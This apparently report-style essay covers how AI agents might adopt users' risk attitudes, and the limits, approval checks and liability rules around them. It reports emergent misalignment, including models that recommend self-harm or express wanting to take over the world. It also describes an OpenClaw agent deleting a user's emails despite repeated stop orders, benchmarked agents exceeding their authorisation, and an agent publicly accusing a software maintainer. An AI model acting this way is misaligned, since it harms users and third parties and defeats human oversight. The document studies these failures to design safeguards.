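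Dhoot and colleagues wanted cautious models for a different reason, which was that a misaligned AI that dislikes gambling with its resources might accept a payment to cooperate with people instead of risking a rebellion. Their target would suit few investors, because an agent that met it exactly would take $139 for certain over a 75% chance of a million dollars. The caution also carried over less well to a user's money than to the model's own computing time, which is a problem for anyone building an agent to manage other people's savings. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended change that would be unwelcome in an agent that gives pension advice.

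A developer could instead apply the risk attitude in ordinary software, without changing the model. The model would list the possible outcomes with their values and probabilities, and a short program would apply the user's exponent. Switching users would only require changing one number, whereas training a separate model for each of a million users would be impractical. This works for booking a flight or choosing a fund, where the outcomes are fairly clear, but it is less useful for deciding how bluntly to word an email. The program also can't account for outcomes the model leaves off its list, such as a possible crash.

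### Risky advice and wider misbehaviour

Training a model to give bad advice can have much worse side effects than impatience. It can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, for example by recommending self-harm or saying it wants to take over the world. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about personal finance had this effect, as did training it on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar result for a small open model, OLMo 3 7B. More than 95% of its answers were acceptable before this training, but training on wrong advice about careers, cars or education produced many bad answers, including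 on topics the training hadn't covered.

Researchers have repeatedly produced emergent misalignment by training models on risky financial advice and on encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Some of this data looks uncomfortably close to what a bold user might want. A developer who trained an agent on the conversations its boldest users rated highly might assemble a similar dataset by accident.

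But accepting a gamble for someone who wants it differs from recommending it to someone who doesn't. In the harmful examples, an assistant typically gives poor advice to a person who trusted it. In a good training set for a bold agent, the user has asked for risk, the agent states the odds correctly, and it bets only the user's own money. A model could learn from such examples to respect what people want, or it could learn that losses don't matter much. We can't tell which from the studies here. Wang and colleagues trained models towards a strongly risk-seeking attitude, and the models' answers to questions about ethics changed little, which is mildly reassuring. However, they didn't test for emergent misalignment, and a questionnaire is weak evidence about how a model will act.

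Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model, one on bold choices that an informed user had requested, one on the same choices presented as advice to someone who hadn't asked for risk, and one on cautious choices. If only the copy trained on unrequested advice misbehaved more widely, developers could train bold agents with more confidence.

Developers can already reduce the danger by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained half on bad or risky advice and half on ordinary conversations. Only one showed much emergent misalignment, misbehaving 18% of the time. It was one of the two trained on risky financial advice. Stopping training early also helps, because models learn the intended task before they start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which studied models trained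 on insecure code, training GPT-4o in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task.

Some danger remains even if the developer doesn't train the model. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether eight examples of risky advice in a prompt can cause wider misbehaviour, and finds that how the prompt frames them affects the result. A developer who puts a bold user's history in the prompt should therefore label it as a record of that user's decisions, and test the agent with it in place.

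Consistency training, one possible remedy, would defeat the purpose of deference. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to answer related questions in the same way. In one of their examples, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. Another version of the question adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Training the model to answer both versions alike teaches it to ignore the user's willingness to take risks, which a deferential agent should take into account. In their experiments, consistency training generally reduced emergent misalignment but tended to make models flatter users more.

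### Checks before release

A developer has to check an agent's risk setting by watching what it does, because asking how much risk it likes to take works fairly well for people but not for models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four open models and measured both their answers to questionnaires and their behaviour in two gambling games. Alterations based on descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but didn't reliably change behaviour in any of 40. Combining two alterations often made a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse.

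The agent should match its user's risk attitude separately for each kind of task it will handle, since a user may be bold about flights and careful with savings. Kocielnik and colleagues found that alterations based on a model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so matching the user on investments is weak evidence that the agent will match them on travel. Tests of the match should use the user's money, not the model's, and present the options in different orders.

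Long jobs need a separate check because an agent's risk attitude could drift over hours of work, especially after a series of wins or losses. Buchanan and Foster measured choices that a model made in a single step, and they leave open whether the same attitude persists when the model reasons at length. A developer can test for drift by offering the same bet near the beginning and near the end of a simulated job. If the agent normally accepts the bet half the time, detecting a rise to 60% takes about 390 runs at each point. The runs should allow as much reasoning as the finished product will, because step-by-step reasoning moved the switching point so far in the lottery game.

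The most important check is that boldness with money doesn't spread to safety. The developer can give otherwise identical agents a cautious, a standard and a bold financial setting, then assign them jobs unrelated to investing, such as driving past a school or deleting files without a backup. The agents should also answer the unrelated questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The narrow effects in Wang and colleagues' study are encouraging, because the same narrowness that makes it hard to teach an agent a user's general attitude would help keep financial boldness from affecting how it drives. But a developer can't count on that after a handful of tests. If the bold agent does nothing dangerous in 300 runs, it could still act dangerously in as many as 1 run in 100.

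## Set the limits and the points where the agent must ask

An agent can pass all of these tests and still do something dangerous once people start using it, so the developer also needs rules that apply whatever risk setting the user chooses. Some will limit the risks the agent can take, and others will make it stop and ask, which leaves the decision to a person who may be busy, tired or reckless.

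### What a limit can measure

A limit works only if software can measure what the limit restricts. Developers can choose among at least five measures, and each will hinder some people who have good reasons to exceed the limit.

| Limit on | Example | What it stops | Whom it frustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | At most $1,000 at risk | Ruin from one bad bet | A rich investor for whom $1,000 is trivial |
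| Reversibility | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | Mistakes that nobody can undo | A clinic that must erase a patient's data today |
| Number of people exposed | No message to more than 50 people | Harm that spreads to many strangers | A school telling 800 parents that it is closed |
| Domain | No court filings | Boldness in work that needs an expert | A lawyer with a routine form to file |
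| Speed | At most 20 deletions an hour | Thousands of errors before anyone notices | An accountant clearing out 5,000 old receipts |

A loss cap usually counts only the user's money, so it would not have stopped the email accusing the bookkeeper of fraud. Counting the people exposed is easy for an email but hard for a car approaching a blind corner. The count also doesn't measure how badly each person could be hurt. The email to the bookkeeper's boss could do more damage than a notice to 800 parents.

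Limits on irreversible actions can give users a lot of protection with few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that businesses had built on Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked about those alone would stop eight times in 1,000 actions. But Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can undo most work. Developers can also make more actions reversible, for example by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it.

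Limits on a domain, or on a type of action such as spending, depend on recognising what the agent is about to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort an agent's tools by type of action, based on their descriptions. In simulated bans on each type of action, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%.

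A speed limit restricts how many mistakes an agent can make before the user notices, though it can't prevent the first one. If the user checks every two hours, an agent that deletes 2,000 emails an hour could delete 4,000 between checks, compared with 40 at the slower rate in the table.

### An agent that trades and pays bills

Suppose an agent manages $20,000 of its user's savings and pays the household bills. The developer sets three limits. The agent may lose at most $1,000 a month by trading, must wait 24 hours before any irreversible transfer above $500 to a new recipient, and may never borrow.

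The simplest loss cap stops all trading once losses reach $1,000, but it doesn't guarantee much. If all $20,000 is in one company's shares and they open 15% lower after bad news, the user has lost $3,000 before the agent can sell. The developer has to limit the stake beforehand. If the cap is $L$ and the worst sudden fall worth planning for is a fraction $d$, then

$$\text{largest stake} = \frac{L}{d}$$

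Under a $1,000 monthly loss cap, the agent could put $5,000 into shares that might fall 20% overnight, but only $1,000 into a bet that could lose everything. The bold investor from the earlier table, who staked $10,000 on a 1 in 4 chance of $30,000, would lose $250 on average instead of $2,500. But the cap resets each month, so a determined gambler could lose $12,000 in a year unless there is also an annual cap. The monthly cap will also annoy patient savers who want the full $20,000 in a broad share fund and don't mind a bad month. The developer could measure their losses over a longer period.

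The ban on borrowing stops the user from losing more than the stake. If the agent added $20,000 of borrowed money to a $5,000 stake, a 20% fall would wipe out the stake and a 30% fall would also leave the user $2,500 in debt. The ban should also cover short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, because their price could rise without limit.

The same ban can cost the user money when a bill is due. Suppose rent of $1,200 is due on the 1st, the account holds $1,100, and the user's wages arrive on the 3rd. A two-day overdraft might cost $5, while paying late might cost $60. An agent that looked a week ahead would see the shortfall in time to sell some shares or ask the user, so it would rarely have to choose between breaking the rule and paying the rent late.

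The waiting period is mainly meant to catch fraud and mistakes. If someone sends a fake $4,200 plumbing invoice, the user has a day to spot it and cancel the payment, provided the agent reports the payment at once and cancelling is easy. A tenant could lose a flat because of the delay if the landlord wants a deposit that day. Since the wait applies only to new recipients, the tenant could avoid it by approving the landlord's bank details before making an offer.

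### Limits that some users can lift

Fixed limits are easier to test and harder to argue with. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has some. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check on the agent's actions that should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. Users can still switch the check off or run the command by hand, so the limit constrains the agent more than the user.

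Other limits should allow exceptions. A professional trader may need to borrow, and a hospital may need to message 10,000 patients in one night. The developer could lift these limits for people who show that they understand the risk, prove who they are or have a professional need.

When a limit protects only the user, the agent can test whether the user understands the risk before lifting it. For example, asking savers how much they could lose in a bad year, then showing them the real figure, reveals more about their understanding than asking them to tick a box. But the user's understanding doesn't justify lifting a limit that protects other people. A passenger who wants the car to speed may know the odds of hitting a cyclist, but the cyclist would still be in danger.

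Identity checks keep children and thieves from lifting limits, and they make it harder for someone to return under a new name after causing harm. They also require users to give up some privacy, and passing one doesn't show that a user is careful.

Professional need is the best reason to relax a limit that protects others, if an employer or licensing body can confirm the need and already supervises the person's work. The exemption should cover only what the job requires. A licensed trader, for example, has no more right than anyone else to drive fast. The exemption should also expire, much as users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can approve a type of action for a single session.

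Suppose 100 of an agent's users have a legitimate need to exceed a limit and 20 reckless users also want to exceed it. A fixed limit blocks all 100 legitimate users. A check that lets through 90 of them and 4 of the reckless users is better than the fixed limit unless the harm done by each reckless user is more than about 22 times the benefit to each legitimate user. The harm could easily be that large for a limit on dangerous driving, but probably not for one on bulk email.

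### How users answer coding agents

Coding agents write and run software on a user's computer, and they have traditionally asked before running commands that might do damage. Their developers have published the best data on how users respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While they worked in a test environment, a plainly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they stopped about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped only about 5%. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers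 would have raised that only to 89.6%, because they caught just six commands that the check let through. People working on their own projects have more to lose and may read more carefully, but they would have to do much better than the testers to match the check.

Many users also loosen their settings. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and 43% had rules covering a whole programming language, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

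Experience seems to change how people supervise. In Anthropic's earlier data, from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they were watching the work and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step. That is plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

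Both companies have since introduced modes in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers describe 10,000 typical Codex actions at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent can do little damage. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, it would have had to ask the user about all 720.

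Anthropic began making its version, auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

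These reviewers still miss things. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

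### When people write their own rules

Yan studied people outside the software industry, who may soon supervise agents that handle their email and travel. The 113 participants oversaw an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. The third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing from "allow," "ask" or "never."

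The people who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the seven unauthorised actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. When asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

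Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already made them safe. Yan also recruited some of that group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a requirement to ask the user as a limit. If an action would seriously endanger other people, the developer has to forbid it rather than rely on each user to refuse it.

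### Asking early, with the odds

Claude Code users refused 3% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Some of those plans were probably poor, but people engage more with a plan than with yet another command in a long series. An agent booking a holiday should therefore ask about a tight connection when it proposes the route, not when the payment page is about to expire. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to demand last-second approval to avoid legal liability, and that approval is genuine only if users have the details and enough attention to consider them.

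Clatterbuck and colleagues' message for bad results, "This outcome had a 20% chance of happening," would be just as useful beforehand. When booking a connection, the agent might say there is a 20% chance of missing the second flight, which would mean a night in Frankfurt, and that a later flight costs $60 more. If anyone else could be affected, the agent should name them too when it asks.

The odds the agent gives must be accurate. A developer can check them by collecting 100 independent cases in which the agent gave an event a 20% chance. If the agent is accurate, the predicted event should happen in roughly 12 to 28 of them.

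An agent also needs instructions for when nobody answers its question. It can usually put off a deletion until someone replies, but not a bill payment. The user can give these instructions when setting up the agent.

### An instruction lost in a crowded inbox

A requirement to ask is useless if the agent forgets it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. The same process had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval.

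A screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows three increasingly blunt orders to stop, sent between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. The agent ignored them, and Yue had to run to the computer it was working on, "like I was defusing a bomb," Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

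Yue said that the large inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The cause isn't completely settled. Yue told another user that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the exchange). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later told her it remembered the rule and had broken it. This answer is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule.

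Whatever the cause, the limit existed only as a sentence in a conversation. If the email account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, forgetting that sentence would have done no harm. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have given Yue plenty of time to reach her computer, and a stop button that worked from her phone would have let her stop the agent without running there. The weeks of success on a small inbox were weak evidence that the limit would hold, since a short conversation may never trigger compaction. Developers should test limits on jobs at least as long as the real ones.

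### Acting beyond the user's authority

Agents also overstep when they haven't forgotten anything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. In one task, a user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code.

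They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The best combination of model, effort and framework, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in 10.5% of its runs, and the worst, which used Z.ai's GLM 5.3, in 26.6%.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks around situations that had tempted agents before, and ordinary errands may tempt them less. They also didn't test the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed others.

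More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped (19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high). They also didn't overstep significantly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9% of those runs, compared with 20.8% of matched runs without such harm). Ordinary pressures, such as something in the user's files that seemed to need attention, led to overstepping more often than instructions planted by an attacker (23.5% compared with 17.6%), so filtering out attacks would leave much of the problem.

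Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, but more careful agents may be more likely to ask. The simulated user was always available and refused anything unauthorised, unlike most of the people in Yan's experiment.

Matching the user's risk attitude wouldn't prevent this kind of overstepping. A bold user may be happy for an agent to gamble with $1,000 and still not want it to post on a forum under their name. Overstepping can also harm third parties. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent whose contribution a software project rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. A rule against publishing anything about a named person without approval would have prevented the post and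 inconvenienced few people who use agents to write code.

### Signs that a limit is too loose or too tight

After release, OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay this adds, how often users override a refusal and which commands the reviewer flags most. Developers of other agents could collect similar figures, but most of these figures have more than one explanation.

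| Sign | Likely meaning | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve almost everything within seconds | Too tight | They have stopped reading, so the request protects nobody |
| Users write blanket permissions or switch the limit off | Too tight | Some people want no limits at all |
| Users finish blocked tasks by hand | Too tight | These are the reckless users the limit was for |
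| Many users sit just below a cap | Too tight | Reckless users are taking all the risk they can |
| Users often undo or interrupt the agent's actions | Too loose | They changed their minds |
| Outsiders complain | Too loose | The user asked for something harmful but low-risk |
| The limit never stops anything | Too loose | Nobody has tried anything dangerous |

The developer can settle many of these cases by reviewing random samples of the actions the limit blocked and of those it allowed. A high share of mistaken blocks doesn't by itself mean that the limit is too tight. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a check blocks 83% of those and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rates from Anthropic's earlier tests. It will stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five-sixths of its blocks are mistakes. If each mistake delays the user by a few seconds, preventing 8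 serious losses is well worth the delays.

User complaints are easier to collect but unrepresentative. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures that users reported. In 4.2% of the reports, an agent had taken a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked when it didn't need to. People are more likely to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary click, so needless requests are probably much more common than the reports suggest. They do harm gradually, as users learn to approve requests without reading them.

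A developer can test whether users still read requests by occasionally inserting a harmless fake one, as in the experiment with testers, after telling users that it will do this. If most people approve a fake request to email their bank details to a stranger, the developer should stop relying on approval for real requests.

### Whether reckless users will simply switch

The usual objection to limits is that the people they are meant for will move to a product without them. Some certainly will. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switched to a mode within Codex that had no enforced restrictions.

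A limit can reduce total harm even if many users leave. Suppose half of the reckless users move to an unrestricted rival, where they are as dangerous as before, and the limit removes 90% of the danger from those who stay. Total harm still falls by 45%. The limit would make things worse overall only if the rival's product made those who left more than 1.9 times as dangerous as they were.

The objection is more useful as a warning against making limits too strict. A limit that prevents 95% of the harm from reckless users who stay, but drives away 40% of them, prevents 57% of the total harm, while a looser limit that prevents 80% and drives away 10% prevents 72%. Needless interruptions are especially counterproductive because they also drive away ordinary users, who give an unrestricted rival the income and respectability it needs to survive.

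Use of automatic reviewers suggests that many people will accept limits that seldom interrupt them. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by text processed, and its share was growing. But these users worked for the company that built it, and nobody has published comparable figures for people who want to gamble or speed.

Developers can also ask for limits in the services that every agent has to use. If a bank holds large transfers to new recipients for a day, a reckless user can't avoid the delay by switching agents.

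## Decide who answers for the harm

Limits will sometimes fail, or allow a risk that turns out badly, and someone will have to explain what happened and pay for the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that deference could reduce the developer's liability, because courts might treat an agent that copied its user very accurately as the user's true representative. They think the developer's moral responsibility and reputation would still be at stake, because it would have built a tool that helps people take harmful risks.

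The legal half of this claim may appeal to developers because it implies that they will owe less if they give users more control. It is only a prediction, but courts have already heard cases about drivers who took risks with a product's help, and those cases give some idea of whether it is right.

### Whether the harm could be nobody's fault

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm that looks like somebody's doing but for which nobody seems responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues set out Robert Sparrow's argument that AI agents will create such gaps. If an autonomous agent causes a crash, the argument goes, responsibility must lie with its developer, its user or the agent itself. But the developer and the user could not control what the agent did, because it was autonomous, and it makes no sense to blame a machine, so nobody is responsible.

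Sven Nyholm replies that AI agents rarely act alone. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to give orders. The adult is still responsible. Similarly, people choose an AI agent's goals, supervise it and can stop it, so what the agent does is partly their doing.

Nyholm applies this to two crashes from 2016. A Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. If the driver was instructed to supervise the car and take over when needed, it makes sense to hold the driver accountable. A Google self-driving car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would give way. Google's engineers monitored and updated that car, and the person inside had no supervising role, so Google was at least partly responsible, as the company accepted. On this account,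 a developer still bears some responsibility when its agent copies a user's attitude to risk, because the developer still trains the agent, updates it and can switch it off.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use a scale from David Shoemaker to consider whether the agent itself could be responsible. The scale runs from merely causing something, through intending it and being able to give reasons for it, to understanding why it is right or wrong. Only someone with that understanding is fully accountable. In 2024 they doubted that agents would soon get beyond causing things. Today's agents can give reasons for what they do, though these may not be the real ones. But an agent has no money of its own to compensate a victim, so a person or a company has to pay.

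Nyholm's reply leaves a smaller problem unsolved. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, point out that a gap also exists when people are responsible, but less so than the harm seems to call for. Suppose an agent works through thousands of steps overnight and wipes a stranger's files. Its user asked for something ordinary, and its developer tested it carefully. Each deserves a little blame, but the stranger has still lost the files. The law can make somebody pay in such cases without proof of fault.

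The idea that a faithful agent's user should answer for the harm it causes has some support. Paula Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, argues that people are responsible for what their true proxies do, within limits. If Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, John's vote counts as Bill's, but Bill isn't to blame if John starts a fight there. A proxy must also guess when it doesn't know what the person would want, as a relative may have to about organ donation. Sweeney warns that people with AI proxies could become responsible for things they would never have done. If a car has no record of its owner driving on ice, the developer's software has to estimate how fast the owner would go, and it would be unfair to make the owner alone answer for that estimate.

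Roughly speaking, in two disputes about chatbots, the business using the chatbot answered for an ordinary mistake, and the designer answered for a weakness that an outsider had exploited. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. When someone tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a new car for $1, the dealer didn't have to sell, and Fullpath, which had designed the chatbot, took responsibility for the flaw.

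We have good reasons to hold developers partly morally responsible for dangers they could easily have prevented, though not for everything a user does. We don't usually blame a carmaker when somebody speeds in a car that can do 130 mph, but a driving agent does the speeding itself, and its developer could prevent that with a limit. The developer also keeps learning how people use the agent.

### The Uber test car

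On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

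| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between unknown object and vehicle |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, which it then expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any braking |
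| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the car sounded its first alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car was about 12 feet from her when the alert sounded. Even then, the software was set to slow the car only gently, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it would avoid a collision altogether.

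The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two systems would interfere, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver hadn't responded, the system would have braked and avoided the collision in 17 variations, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system available while Uber's software was driving.

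Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no such use. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, she has since said that she was only listening to the show and was looking at a work phone, where Uber had told her to monitor messages. Uber says she was supposed to do that only when she wasn't driving. She also believed an automatic braking system was on.

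Clatterbuck and colleagues wonder whether anyone in the operator's position could realistically have stopped in time. But the NTSB reported that, in a test under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

But Uber should have expected Vasquez's attention to lapse. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the in-car video of them. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk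 while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Still, the outcome bears out a whistleblower's complaint, quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, that Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility."

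Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against last-second requests for approval. Such a request gives a user about as much chance to step in as the car's alert gave Vasquez. Users also need to know which safeguards are running, since a driver who believes the car will brake by itself will watch the road less carefully. The developer can record when each request appeared, what information it included and how long the user took to answer. If most approvals take half a second, the developer should not use them to shift blame to the user.

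### Negligent and reckless developers

The distinction between the driver who never checks the brakes and the one who knows they are bad also applies to developers. A developer is negligent if it releases a bold driving setting without testing how the car behaves near pedestrians. It is reckless if it releases the setting after its tests show that the setting endangers pedestrians.

Clatterbuck and colleagues trace the duty of care to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case about a manufacturer's responsibility to its customers. This duty requires people to take reasonable care not to injure those they should have in mind when they act. The maker of a driving agent owes it to cyclists as well as passengers. Users who choose a bold profile after seeing its record accept some responsibility, but only for their own losses.

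A developer that skips testing so that it can't be accused of knowingly ignoring a danger would have a poor defence, because negligence covers dangers it should have found. A developer can also become reckless long after release by leaving a setting unchanged as reports of near misses accumulate.

Uber's conduct shows how the two can occur together. It knew that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off, but the NTSB found that it had not adequately recognised the risk that its operators would become complacent. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, no jury decided whether it had been negligent or reckless towards her.

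### Snapchat's speed filter

Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, used to let people show their speed on a photo or video. Many users suspected that the app would reward them for a picture taken at 100 mph or more, according to a lawsuit by the parents of two young men. Their sons and a third man died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 mph. One of the passengers had used this feature minutes earlier.

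Snap, the company behind the app, relied on Section 230, a US law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish through them. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (Judge Wardlaw, 2021), a federal appeals court rejected that defence because the parents were objecting to the app's design, not to anybody's post. The court did not decide whether the design was negligent or had caused the crash.

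A setting that makes a car drive faster is also a design choice, so Section 230 seems unlikely to protect its developer. The law is less clear when an agent emails a user's false accusation to someone else. In *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks Section 230 probably still applies when an alleged design defect results in content from other people.

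A second case is closer to the problem of reckless users because the victim had no part in the risk. In 2015 Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car in Georgia at 107 mph. Maynard and his wife alleged that she had just told her passengers she was trying to reach 100 mph to post it on Snapchat. Two lower courts rejected their claim against Snap. The second held that a manufacturer's duty to design safe products doesn't extend to people hurt by someone else's deliberate misuse.

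Georgia's Supreme Court disagreed. In *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc* (2022), Justice Colvin wrote that manufacturers must take reasonable care to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, with no blanket exception for deliberate misuse. The Maynards alleged that Snap knew of at least one earlier crash and had warned users not to "Snap and drive." Snap cited that warning in its defence, but the court listed it among the alleged facts suggesting that Snap could foresee the danger. A developer that does nothing more than tell users to choose the bold setting responsibly may likewise be creating evidence against itself.

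To decide whether a developer with a duty has breached it, a Georgia jury compares the danger of a design with its usefulness and with the alternatives. Suppose that each year a speed cap would inconvenience a million users by 20 cents each, or $200,000 in total, and would prevent three injuries costing $200,000 each. A developer that left out the cap would save its users $200,000 but cost other people $600,000, which would be hard to defend. Georgia's courts also consider how severe the danger is, whether the user could have avoided it and many other things, so a calculation like this can't settle a case.

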